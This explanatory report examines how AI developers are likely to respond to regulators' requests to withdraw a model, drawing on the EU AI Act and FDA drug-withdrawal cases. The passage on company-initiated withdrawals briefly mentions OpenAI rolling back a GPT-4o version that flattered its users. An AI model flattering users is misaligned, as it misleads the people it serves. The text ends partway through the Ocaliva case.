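# How AI developers are likely to respond when regulators ask them to withdraw a deployed model

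## What it means to withdraw an AI model, and what has to be forecast

AI developers supply models, the trained programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing share of other software. A regulator may ask a developer to take a released model off the market, for instance because the model helps people break into computer systems. The developer can agree, offer a smaller concession, delay, go to court or refuse. Forecasters need to estimate the developer's first response, whether it will withdraw the model and, if so, how many days that will take. They also need to know which facts would change those estimates.

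The question became practical on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Six weeks later a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). He answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission's actual steps have been milder. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), and in late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,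 2026).

Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, though no longer unthinkable. That is a judgment about whether a regulator will ask for one, whereas the forecast needed here is what the developer would do once asked. The two probabilities are easy to confuse. A forecaster who thinks the Commission would never dare to ask still doesn't know how OpenAI would respond if it did.

### Withdrawal, recall and restriction

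Withdrawal means ending the supply of a model, so that no new user can get it. Recall means getting back or disabling a model that users already have. Restriction means leaving a model on the market but limiting who may use it, where they may use it, or what they may use it for.

The EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall in much the same way. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, withdrawal is "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. Deployers are people and organisations that use a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

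Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a developer could withdraw a model in the legal sense while copies of it continued to circulate. Both also concern an "AI system", meaning a working product such as a chatbot. Article 93 of the Act instead gives the Commission the power to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a "model", the trained component inside the product. The natural reading is to substitute "model" for "AI system" in the definitions, but this works imperfectly, especially for recall, which is defined in terms of deployers. A private person chatting at home is not a deployer. Article 3 does not define restriction. Cornelißen suggests it could mean that certain model versions or features are unavailable in the EU. The Act covers the Union market, so a developer can withdraw a model there and still sell it in New York.

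The practical meaning of the three words depends on who holds the model's trained parameters, or weights. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer stops offering access to new users | The developer deletes the download and asks other sites that carry it to do the same |
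| Recall | The developer switches off access for existing users | The developer asks people to delete their copies, and cannot make them |
| Restriction | The developer blocks some users, countries, uses or features | The developer changes the licence for future downloads |

Withdrawing a hosted model usually also recalls it, since every use depends on the developer's servers. The two differ only if the developer closes the model to new customers but lets existing ones continue. Withdrawing an open-weight model does not recall the copies people have already downloaded. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers can respond to dangerous models after release, limits its proposals to models whose developer controls access and calls the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source ones. That is still the case because the copies are on other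 people's machines. A developer that hosts an open-weight model itself can shut down its own service, but other companies will still be running theirs.

A restriction can also lead to a full withdrawal. *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that a US directive in June 2026 barred only foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from two Anthropic models, and that Anthropic took both offline. A developer that cannot tell which of its users a restriction covers must either breach it or cut off everyone.

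A forecast also needs to specify what might be withdrawn. A developer can withdraw a model and keep the chatbot running on an older one. Most users might barely notice, but software that a business had built on that exact version might stop working.

### Requests, orders and a company's own decisions

A company may lawfully decline a request to withdraw a model, but it would break the law by ignoring an order from a regulator or a court. The heading on the letter does not settle which one the company has received, as an example from EU law shows.

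Under Article 93, titled "Power to request measures", the European Commission "may request" that a provider withdraw a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). A formal request is in effect an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply (European Commission, *Article 101*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would be more than €9 billion.

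The order works slowly, however. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Neither article lets the Commission switch off a model itself, so a developer willing to risk the fine could keep the model on sale while the procedure ran. An interim measure, by contrast, is an order that takes effect at once, before the dispute is decided.

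In practice, regulators also make requests earlier and less formally than Article 93 suggests. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and keeps its enforcement powers for cases where those talks are not enough. If an official suggests in such a meeting that a model should be withdrawn, the developer can decline without breaking any law, but it knows the Commission could then use those powers. A backstop power is a legal power to compel that a regulator holds in reserve while it asks for voluntary action. A forecaster should expect developers to respond differently to requests with and without a backstop power, even when the wording is identical. The older industries can help to measure that difference.

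Developers also withdraw models with no regulator involved. They retire old models as new ones replace them, and they roll back updates that go wrong, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. O'Brien and colleagues give two earlier cases. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up.

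These cases show that a developer can remove a hosted model within hours, but they are poor evidence of what it would do if a regulator asked. Neither Tay nor Galactica had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more software depends on them. Lost revenue and the fear of losing customers to a less careful competitor also make companies less willing. A company that withdraws a model for its own reasons has already judged the withdrawal acceptable, so counting such cases as compliance would overstate how willing developers are to comply with regulators.

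A case counts as a response to a regulator only if a dated document shows that the regulator asked first. This rule can be hard to apply because companies tend to call a withdrawal "voluntary" whether or not an official contacted them beforehand.

### The five first responses

A company's first response when asked to withdraw a model takes one of five forms, and each has a clear example in the older industries.

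- Comply: the company does what the regulator asked. Eisai agreed to withdraw its weight-loss drug Belviq in February 2020, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked it to because of a possible cancer risk.
- Offer a partial measure: the company does less than the regulator asked. In February 2014 Graco recalled millions of child car seats with sticking buckles but left out the infant seats that the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also wanted recalled.
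- Delay: the company neither refuses nor acts. Hoechst Marion Roussel went on selling the allergy drug Seldane for about a year after the FDA proposed in January 1997 to end its approval, until a replacement was ready.
- Contest: the company uses a formal procedure, such as a hearing or a lawsuit. When the FDA proposed in October 2020 to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, the manufacturer asked for a hearing.
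- Refuse: the company says no and carries on. ARC Automotive in May 2023 rejected NHTSA's request that it recall about 67 million airbag inflators.

Some responses fit more than one category, so a forecaster has to decide in advance how to classify them. What the company does should count for more than what it says. For example, AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic took its models offline in June 2026 while stating that it disagreed with the government's handling of the matter. That response counts as compliance. Delay and contest can look alike from outside, since a lawsuit also gives the company more time. But unlike plain delay, a contest has a docket and a judge or hearing officer who will eventually end it, so a forecaster can estimate its length from similar proceedings.

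A developer told to change or remove a model might stop serving the country altogether. This is a form of refusal, but it is confusing to score. The time to removal is short because local users lose the model quickly, yet the company has conceded nothing about the model and still sells it everywhere else.

Developers can take many partial measures with a hosted AI model. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking certain users, capping how many prompts people can send, filtering outputs, removing features such as the ability to retrain the model on one's own data, and banning high-stakes uses, all of which stop short of their last category, shutdown. A drug company cannot take a side effect out of a pill that is already on the shelf, but an AI developer can often change a hosted model the same day. EU procedure makes offering a partial measure even more attractive. If a provider of one of the most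 advanced models offers commitments during the structured dialogue that can precede an Article 93 request, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. Christoph likens this to how companies settle EU competition cases. It is therefore reasonable to start with a higher probability of a partial measure for a hosted model than the drug record alone would support, and then check it against the few AI cases.

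### The facts to record for each case

Comparing a pill with a chatbot is only possible if each case yields the same facts. There are six of them.

| Fact | How to fill it in |
|---|---|
| Date of the request | The earliest dated document in which the regulator asks for removal |
| Power behind it | None, a backstop power, an order or an interim measure, with the name of the law |
| First response | One of the five, judged by conduct |
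| Days to removal | From that first request to the end of supply in that jurisdiction |
| Final outcome | Withdrawal, recall, restriction or no change, and whether the company, the regulator or a court brought it about |
| Conditions of return | What has to happen before the product can come back |

A company's first response and the final outcome need separate entries because they often differ. In April 2021 Peloton publicly attacked a US safety warning about its Tread+ treadmill, then recalled the machine less than three weeks later. Someone who recorded only one of these would wrongly conclude either that Peloton cooperated from the start or that the treadmill stayed on sale.

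The number of days until removal is the hardest outcome to handle, because some products are never withdrawn. Suppose three products come off the market after 10, 20 and 60 days, and two others are still on sale after 400. The average for the three that were withdrawn is 30 days. The median for all five is 60 days, and the true average is unknown but above 170. Dropping the unfinished cases makes regulators look faster than they are, so those cases stay in the data, recorded as "more than 400 days". Disputes that companies and regulators settle in private are missing from the data, and any forecast has to allow for that bias.

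The conditions for returning to the market matter more for AI than for most goods. Withdrawn drugs occasionally return. The bowel drug Lotronex left the US market in 2000 and came back a year and a half later, in 2002, under tight limits on prescribing. By contrast, a developer that still has the weights and the servers can restore a hosted model as quickly as it removed it, and a company that expects to be back within weeks has much less reason to fight the withdrawal.

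### Why drugs, cars and consumer products

There are few AI disputes to learn from, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models are four months old. But American regulators have been arguing with drug companies, carmakers and manufacturers of household goods for decades, leaving dated letters, hearing transcripts and court rulings. Those records cover companies that gave in the same day and others that held out for years, often against the same agency using the same statute.

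Each industry also resembles AI in a different respect. A drug cannot be repaired, so disputes over drugs tend to be about whether the product stays on sale, and for whom. Cars usually can be repaired, so a carmaker will argue about how cheap a fix the regulator will accept, much as an AI developer might argue about filters. In consumer products, a regulator that cannot quickly force a recall sometimes warns the public instead. These industries resemble AI most in how companies weigh lost sales, lawsuits and whether the agency can make them act. They resemble it least in speed, because an AI developer can disable a model by changing a setting on its own servers, and no carmaker has ever been able to disable every car it sold that way.

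## How the FDA gets a drug withdrawn, and why most companies agree

The FDA has to approve a prescription drug before a company can sell it, and it can later withdraw that approval. Doing so against the company's wishes is slow, and the company can usually keep selling the drug in the meantime. FDA officials therefore tend to ask first and hold the formal procedure in reserve. In five of six well-known cases since 2000, the company had agreed by the day the FDA announced its request. In the sixth, the company took 28 days to agree. These quick agreements partly reflect when the FDA chooses to go public, so they are weaker evidence that companies do what regulators ask than they first appear.

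### The formal procedure

eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the US government's online text of the rule, lists the FDA's legal grounds for withdrawing a drug. The agency must open a case if it finds that a drug is unsafe for its approved use, that new evidence leaves the drug "not shown to be safe", that there is no longer substantial evidence that it works, or that the company's application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. It may also open one over lesser failings, such as missing records, poor manufacturing or a misleading label that the company did not correct. The wording on new evidence greatly helps the FDA because officials need only show that the case for a drug's safety no longer holds, not that the drug is dangerous. AI developers generally need no approval to release a model, so their regulators lack that advantage.

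The FDA first sends the company a notice of opportunity for a hearing, which explains why it proposes to withdraw approval. The company has 30 days to request the hearing. If it does, a presiding officer takes evidence from both sides, the FDA commissioner makes the final decision, and the company can appeal to a federal court. The hearing comes before the withdrawal takes effect, according to RAPS's *Marketing Authorization Transfers, Renewals, and Administrative Changes*, a guide for people who handle drug approvals. The FDA has a faster process for drugs it approved early on preliminary evidence.

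The FDA can refuse a hearing if it thinks the company has raised no real dispute, but it risks being overruled in court. In August 1972 it denied a hearing to the makers of animal feed additives containing the hormone DES and withdrew their approvals at once, as Environmental Law Reporter (1974) recounts. A federal appeals court later overturned the decision.

### The emergency power and its one use

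If the Secretary of Health finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary can also suspend a drug's approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The Secretary has to make this decision personally and cannot delegate it to the FDA.

A Secretary has used the emergency power once, in 1977, against phenformin. The drug lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes, but it could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. The dates here come from Judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* in a lawsuit over the suspension. On 22 April the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the Secretary to act. FDA officials opened the ordinary withdrawal case on 6 May and scheduled hearings for October. They estimated that a final decision could take six to twelve months, during which between 10 and 700 people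 might die. The Secretary suspended the approvals on 25 July and gave the manufacturers 90 days to end general sales. Even the emergency route took 94 days from petition to order, and 184 days from petition to the end of general sales.

The Secretary had considered how bad the harm would be if the drug stayed on sale during the ordinary procedure, how likely that harm was, how sudden removal would affect current patients, whether the ordinary procedure would probably end in withdrawal anyway, and whether anything else could protect the public. Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that an imminent hazard had to be a crisis. Judge Corcoran ruled that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely in the time the ordinary procedure would take. He also accepted the 90-day delay and a scheme to keep supplying the few patients who needed the drug. The plaintiffs were users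 of the drug, not its makers, and businesses that rely on an AI model could similarly sue over its withdrawal.

Phenformin is the only drug ever removed this way, according to the James Lind Library's *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*. When the Health Research Group asked for a ban on two painkillers in 1984, Health Secretary Margaret Heckler found no imminent hazard and sought label changes instead, as Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reported. A company facing an FDA request can reasonably consider this power unlikely to be used against it.

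### The request, and what the company gets for agreeing

Under the rule, the FDA may informally tell a company that a problem is serious enough for its drug to leave the market, and may ask the company to give up its right to a hearing, let the FDA withdraw the approval, and stop selling the drug voluntarily. If the company agrees, the FDA in return publishes a short notice with both sides' views of the reasons, and does not make the formal finding against the drug that a contested case could produce.

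When Endo agreed to withdraw its opioid painkiller Opana ER, it stressed publicly that neither the FDA's request nor its own decision reflected "a finding that the product is not safe or effective when taken as prescribed" (Endo, 2017).

### Six requests that companies accepted

The table gives the six cases, with Vioxx added as a contrast. Merck withdrew that drug without an FDA request.

| Drug and company | What happened before the request | Public request | Days to agreement |
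|---|---|---|---|
| Rezulin (diabetes), Warner-Lambert | Several stronger liver warnings; from June 1999, doctors were no longer to start patients on Rezulin alone | 21 March 2000 | 0 |
| Bextra (pain), Pfizer | Stronger warning about skin reactions, December 2004 | 7 April 2005 | 0 |
| Zelnorm (irritable bowel syndrome), Novartis | Warning about severe diarrhoea, 2004; Novartis gave the FDA pooled trial data on heart risk, early 2007 | 30 March 2007 | 0 |
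| Darvon and Darvocet (pain), Xanodyne | Stronger overdose warning and an FDA-required heart study, 2009 | 19 November 2010 | 0 |
| Opana ER (pain), Endo | New tablet meant to resist abuse, 2012 | 8 June 2017 | 28 |
| Belviq (weight loss), Eisai | Long-term trial that the FDA had required; public alert about cancer, 14 January 2020 | 13 February 2020 | 0 |
| Vioxx (pain), Merck | Almost two years of talks over a heart warning, ending in April 2002 | None; Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 | Not applicable |

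The zeros in the table exclude any talks before the FDA made its request public. FDA (2020) announced its Belviq request and Eisai's agreement in the same notice, so the two had already talked. Bextra is the only case with a public record of the time between the private request and the announcement. The FDA asked Pfizer late on Wednesday 6 April, according to The Washington Times (2005), and announced Pfizer's agreement the next day. A forecaster who knows of a private request should allow for an unknown period of talks in addition to the time shown in the table.

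Opana ER probably looks different because the FDA went public before Endo had agreed to withdraw the drug. Endo at first delayed, and on the day of the request Endo (2017) said it was "evaluating the full range of potential options" and pointed out that more than half of the FDA's outside advisers had wanted the drug to stay on sale under tighter restrictions. The same panel had voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. FDA (2017) had warned that it would formally withdraw the approval if Endo declined. Four weeks after the request, Endo agreed to withdraw the drug.

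This case also most resembles a dispute over AI misuse. The FDA objected to what abusers did with the drug, while Endo defended it "when used as intended". Endo had already tried a technical fix, a tablet that was harder to crush and snort. Abusers injected it instead, and the FDA linked the injections to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. If a developer responds to a withdrawal request by offering new filters, the regulator may want evidence that they will work, as the FDA did when it refused to let Endo describe the new tablet as abuse-deterrent.

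Most of the companies agreed to withdraw their drugs without accepting the FDA's reasoning. Eisai (2020) said that it read the trial data differently and that Belviq's benefits still outweighed its risks. The trial had found cancer in 7.7% of patients on the drug and 7.1% of those on a placebo, a gap small enough to leave room for disagreement. Pfizer said it disagreed with the FDA about Bextra but would defer to the agency. Novartis maintained that Zelnorm helped suitable patients, and Warner-Lambert said sensational press coverage had made it impossible to judge Rezulin fairly. An AI developer's public objection to a withdrawal request is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse.

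A company may also agree to withdraw a drug before supply ends. Endo planned a gradual removal so that patients had time to see their doctors, so removal took longer than the 28 days to agreement. For Belviq, Eisai gave up its hearing rights on 13 February 2020, but the FDA ended the approval only on 17 September, according to FDA's *Eisai, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Two New Drug Application for BELVIQ* (2020). Counting to the formal date would overstate the length of the dispute by 217 days.

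A company can agree to stop selling a drug without ruling out selling it again. Pfizer agreed only to suspend sales of Bextra "pending further discussions", in the words of the FDA announcement, but the drug never returned to the market. Zelnorm did return in 2019, for women under 65 without a history of certain heart and circulatory problems.

### Vioxx, and the problem of counting

Merck itself decided to withdraw Vioxx, after a trial in which patients taking it had about twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on a placebo. FDA officials had spent almost two years negotiating a label change after an earlier trial, but they had not asked Merck to take the drug off the market. *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005), an internal memo by two senior FDA officials, describes the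 withdrawal as voluntary. Five months after Merck acted, an FDA advisory panel recommended keeping Vioxx available with strong warnings, according to KFF Health News' *Pfizer Suspends Sales of COX-2 Inhibitor Bextra at Request of FDA*.

*US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) nevertheless classes it as banned by the FDA. The paper lists 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026, of which manufacturers discontinued 88 and the FDA withdrew 78. The list is useful for finding cases, but it can't be used to calculate how often companies comply with withdrawal requests. It doesn't distinguish companies that acted on their own initiative from those that agreed after a request, and it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale after a company refused.

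The same gap affects the six cases above. *FDA Calls to Remove Endo Opioid From US Market* (Brennan, 2017) describes public FDA requests to remove a drug as "a relative rarity". If a company turned down a private request and the FDA let the matter drop, there may be no record of it. The six cases include only requests that worked, so the true acceptance rate is probably lower than six out of six.

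### The years before the request

Companies reach these agreements quickly compared with the years that often pass between the first report of harm and a drug's withdrawal. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, reference books and medical journals worldwide for drugs withdrawn because of side effects. They compared the year harm was first reported in print with the year any country first withdrew the drug. The median gap was six years, and for the middle half of the drugs it ranged from one to 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

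Those figures cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn somewhere, so they leave out harmful drugs still on sale. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the sample only if a country withdrew it within about eight years, which makes the gap for newer drugs look shorter than it is. Withdrawals are also often limited to one country. Onakpoya and colleagues found that 179 of the 462 products were withdrawn in a single country and only 43 worldwide.

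Darvon is an extreme example. Campaigners first petitioned the FDA to ban it in 1978 and again in 2006, and Britain banned it in 2005, according to the reference site ProCon. The FDA didn't ask Xanodyne to withdraw it until 2010, and the forecaster starts counting from that request.

The FDA itself is part of the explanation. DePeau-Wilson argues in *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* that the agency relies too much on companies' own studies and on industry fees, which made up 46% of its budget in 2022. He adds that it acts faster on safety problems than on drugs that don't work. All six requests in the table concerned safety.

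### Why companies agree so quickly

The threat of a hearing was real in these cases. Jenkins and Seligman recommended on 6 April 2005 that the FDA ask Pfizer to withdraw Bextra and begin formal proceedings if it refused. But a hearing would have let Pfizer keep selling a drug that had earned $1.24 billion in the US the year before. Pfizer could also have cited the FDA's own advisers. According to California Healthline's *Pfizer Suspends Sales of Bextra Amid Broader Efforts by FDA*, they had recommended in February that Bextra stay on the market with strong warnings. If Pfizer had cared only about how long it could legally sell Bextra, it should have asked for the hearing, so something else must have made the extra months of sales worth less than they appear.

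Doctors are the most likely reason that most companies agree. Patients cannot buy a prescription drug without them, and on the day of the Belviq request the FDA told doctors to stop prescribing it and to contact patients already taking it. After that, the legal right to keep selling a drug is worth little. Investors seem to have reasoned the same way about Opana ER. Endo's shares fell 13.6% on the day of the request, four weeks before the company agreed to withdraw the drug, according to The Pharma Letter's *Endo pulls Opana ER from US market* (2017). No one plays the doctor's role for ordinary users of AI models, although cloud platforms and large corporate customers might play a similar one if a regulator warned them directly.

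Injury lawsuits also give companies a reason to agree. Anyone harmed by a drug after the FDA has publicly said that its risks outweigh its benefits has a much stronger claim, so every further sale adds to the company's liability. Lawsuits can even lead a company to withdraw a drug without FDA pressure. Bindel and Seifert list doxylamine, a popular treatment for nausea in pregnancy, which its manufacturer stopped selling after suits over suspected birth defects. But withdrawing a drug does little to reduce liability for harm already done. Merck withdrew Vioxx unprompted and still agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims. How strongly liability would influence AI developers would depend on whether courts hold them responsible for what users do with a model, which is far less settled than a drugmaker's liability for side effects.

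It is harder to test whether companies agree because they depend on the FDA for other products. Pfizer had a lot to protect. In the same announcement that ended Bextra, the FDA let Pfizer keep selling Celebrex, a similar painkiller with $3.3 billion in annual US sales, provided it added a boxed warning and ran a long-term safety study. A fight over Bextra would have hurt Pfizer's talks with the FDA about Celebrex. Yet Xanodyne, a far smaller company, agreed just as fast, so a large portfolio isn't necessary for quick agreement. Having a substitute to sell may have mattered to Pfizer as much as the FDA's goodwill, because some Bextra patients could switch to Celebrex.

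All six companies agreed to withdraw their drugs, and most faced all four pressures, so comparing them cannot show which pressure led them to agree. The best evidence comes from companies that faced the same agency and hearing procedure but contested withdrawal.

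## Drug companies that refused or fought a withdrawal

Few companies fight the FDA to the end. The agency forced the premature-birth drug Makena off the market in April 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the FDA had never before done this to a drug it had approved early, based on promising data. Other manufacturers had given in once an order was clearly coming. Those that resisted held out for between three days and two and a half years, depending largely on whether they could keep selling the drug during the dispute.

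Most of these disputes involve accelerated approval, which the FDA uses for serious diseases. The agency approves a drug on an early sign of benefit, such as slower tumour growth on scans, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients are better off. If that trial fails, the FDA by law "may" withdraw the approval. Companies rely heavily on that word because it lets the agency leave an unproven drug on sale.

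### Avastin, 2010 to 2011

Genentech, part of the Swiss company Roche, already sold Avastin for several cancers when the FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in February 2008. In the trial behind that decision, women who took Avastin with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel went about 5.5 months longer before their cancer progressed than women on paclitaxel alone, but they did not live significantly longer. In two confirmatory trials, the delay was only 0.9 to 2.9 months, again with no gain in survival, according to an internal memo by the head of the FDA's cancer drug office (Pazdur 2010, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*). Pazdur attributed the deaths of 0.8% to 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials to Avastin.

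Genentech submitted the results on 16 November 2009. The FDA's outside advisers voted 12 to 1 against the breast cancer use in July 2010, and on 16 December FDA drug officials formally proposed withdrawing approval for it. Genentech requested a hearing a week later. After the hearing on 28 and 29 June 2011, Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval on 18 November (FDA, 2012), 337 days after the proposal.

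Genentech argued that Avastin worked well with paclitaxel in particular, and that the confirmatory trials had paired it with other chemotherapy drugs. Pazdur answered that Genentech had itself proposed those trials as confirmation, and that nobody had shown a special interaction between Avastin and paclitaxel. He also pointed out that the first trial had stopped early, when chance can make a drug's benefit look larger than it is.

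The company then asked to keep the approval while it ran a new trial with paclitaxel. FDA's *Proposal To Withdraw Approval for the Breast Cancer Indication for Bevacizumab; Hearing* (2011) listed that request as one of the hearing's three issues, because the law said FDA "may" withdraw an approval, not that it must. The Hospitalist reported that FDA staff expected results to take at least three years from the start of enrolment. All six advisers at the hearing sided with the staff.

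In August 2011 Genentech made a last offer. It would add a formal risk-management programme and, according to BioSpace's *Genentech Takes Another Shot at Convincing FDA to Keep Avastin Available*, rewrite the label to steer doctors to the "most appropriate" cases. Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim* reported that Hamburg refused because the company couldn't say which women would benefit. Genentech did not appeal.

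Patients did much of the public arguing. Some women said Avastin was keeping them alive, and Republican politicians cited the case as an example of rationing, according to Pollack's *F.D.A. Revokes Approval of Avastin as Breast Cancer Drug*. The F.D.A. still revoked the approval. Hamburg took nearly five months after the hearing to decide, which Pollack saw as a sign of how sensitive the decision was.

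The FDA's decision was a restriction that left Avastin on sale for other cancers. Doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, and Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, said it would keep paying. Yet Avastin's US sales fell 15% in the first nine months of 2011, while the hearing process kept the breast cancer approval in force. Genentech said the FDA's move had sharply cut the drug's use for breast cancer.

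### Makena, 2019 to 2023

The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection, in February 2011 for pregnant women who had previously had a premature baby. In the first trial, of 463 women, 36% of those on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, mostly outside the US, and by 2019 it had found no difference in premature births or in the babies' health.

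Makena's withdrawal took much longer than Avastin's, and the dates in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) show why. FDA drug officials proposed withdrawing Makena on 5 October 2020. Its manufacturer, AMAG, asked for a hearing nine days later, and Covis Pharma then bought AMAG and took over the case.

| Stage | Avastin (days) | Makena (days) |
|---|---|---|
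| Proposal to the company's request for a hearing | 7 | 9 |
| Request to the FDA granting the hearing | 62 | 308 |
| Grant to the first day of the hearing | 125 | 425 |
| First day of the hearing to the decision | 143 | 171 |
| Total | 337 | 913 |

The FDA took 308 days to grant AMAG the hearing it had requested. The acting commissioner had to hand off the case because she had worked on it earlier. Over the following year Witten, the presiding officer, had to settle disputes over documents, choose advisers and agree on the questions they would vote on. Covis contributed to that delay, but the FDA's slowness helped the company at least as much as its lawyers could.

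At the October 2022 hearing, Covis conceded that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, but argued that it had enrolled women at lower risk than the first trial had. Covis then reported that Makena had lengthened pregnancies among 87 higher-risk women out of the 391 American participants. It had chosen both the group and the way of measuring the effect after seeing the results. When FDA officials repeated one of Covis's subgroup analyses on the first trial, they did not find the same pattern.

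Covis offered to limit Makena to higher-risk women, stop promoting it and run a trial of about 400 women over four to six years. It promised to withdraw the drug if the trial failed or could not enrol enough patients. Covis's *Proposed Path Forward While Makena Remains on the Market* (Chari, 2022) reported a survey in which 80% of doctors said they would probably recommend such a trial to a patient if Makena kept its approval, but only 15% if the FDA withdrew it. The patient representative on the advisory panel disagreed, saying that if the drug were on the market, "I would find a way to get it" rather than risk a placebo. The panel voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during a new trial.

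Shortly after the vote, Covis offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily. It wanted a wind-down in which current patients could finish their 21-week course and pharmacies could use up existing stock, according to its statement on Medthority. FDA officials turned the offer down. They said in Pink Sheet's *Makena* that a formal order would give more certainty than a promise to withdraw later, and would remove the generic versions at the same time. The commissioner and chief scientist issued the order on 6 April 2023, effective immediately.

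A late offer to comply may therefore fail to end a dispute, particularly if other suppliers sell the same product. Other companies that host copies of an open-weight AI model are in much the same position as the generic manufacturers.

Makena stayed on sale throughout the dispute, BioPharma Dive reported. But its sales had fallen from $322.3 million in 2018 to $122.1 million in 2019, before the FDA proposed withdrawing it, according to Pharma Manufacturing.

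### Pepaxto and the 2022 reform

Oncopeptides, a small Swedish company, won accelerated approval for Pepaxto in February 2021 for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had run out of other treatments. By June a confirmatory trial had failed, and patients on Pepaxto had survived for less time than those in the comparison group. The company sent the FDA a new analysis that reassessed 29 patients. The FDA stopped further testing the next day and issued a public safety alert three weeks later.

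FDA officials met Oncopeptides on 19 October 2021, nine days before a planned public meeting of outside advisers. On 22 October the company asked the FDA to withdraw its drug's approval, and the agency cancelled the advisers' meeting. The company took back its request on 13 January 2022, according to an FDA timeline. Oncopeptides (2022) announced that it now thought the survival results varied too much between groups of patients to justify giving up the approval, although it had no plans to resume US sales.

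The retraction delayed the agency by most of a year, because the advisers did not meet until September 2022. They voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. The FDA asked for withdrawal again in December, and the company defended the drug, particularly for older patients who had not had a transplant. The Hospitalist noted that both the EU and Britain had approved it by then. The FDA formally proposed withdrawal in the summer of 2023 and withdrew the approval on 23 February 2024.

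Congress had changed the rules in between, in a law that took effect on 29 December 2022. Before that, a company with an accelerated approval could demand a hearing of the kind that Genentech and Covis had. Under the new procedure the FDA has to:

- give the company notice and an explanation;
- offer it a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal;
- take public comments and respond to them;
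- consult outside advisers if the company asks, unless advisers have already considered the question.

Congress also let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval. Companies must report on their trials every six months, and failing to pursue one diligently is now illegal. The reform did not apply to Makena because its case had already begun.

Pepaxto was the first drug the FDA removed under the new procedure. It took about seven months from proposal to decision, compared with 30 for Makena and 11 for Avastin, according to Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*. But Oncopeptides had no sales to protect, because Pepaxto had been off the US market since October 2021, and the advisers had voted before the proposal. A company defending hundreds of millions of dollars a year would use every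 step of the procedure. The reform also does little to shorten the time before a formal proposal, which for Pepaxto came about two years after the failed trial. The case is therefore good evidence that the FDA can now finish a withdrawal like this one quickly, but only weak evidence that it will start one sooner.

### Ocaliva, 2024 to 2025

Ocaliva treats primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. Intercept sold it in the US and Advanz Pharma sold it in Europe, where it had a conditional approval, similar to accelerated approval in the US. The confirmatory trial did not show that it prevented death or liver failure. The companies argued that the trial was flawed because patients on the placebo could get Ocaliva from their own doctors and many had left the study, and that data from ordinary medical practice gave a fairer picture.

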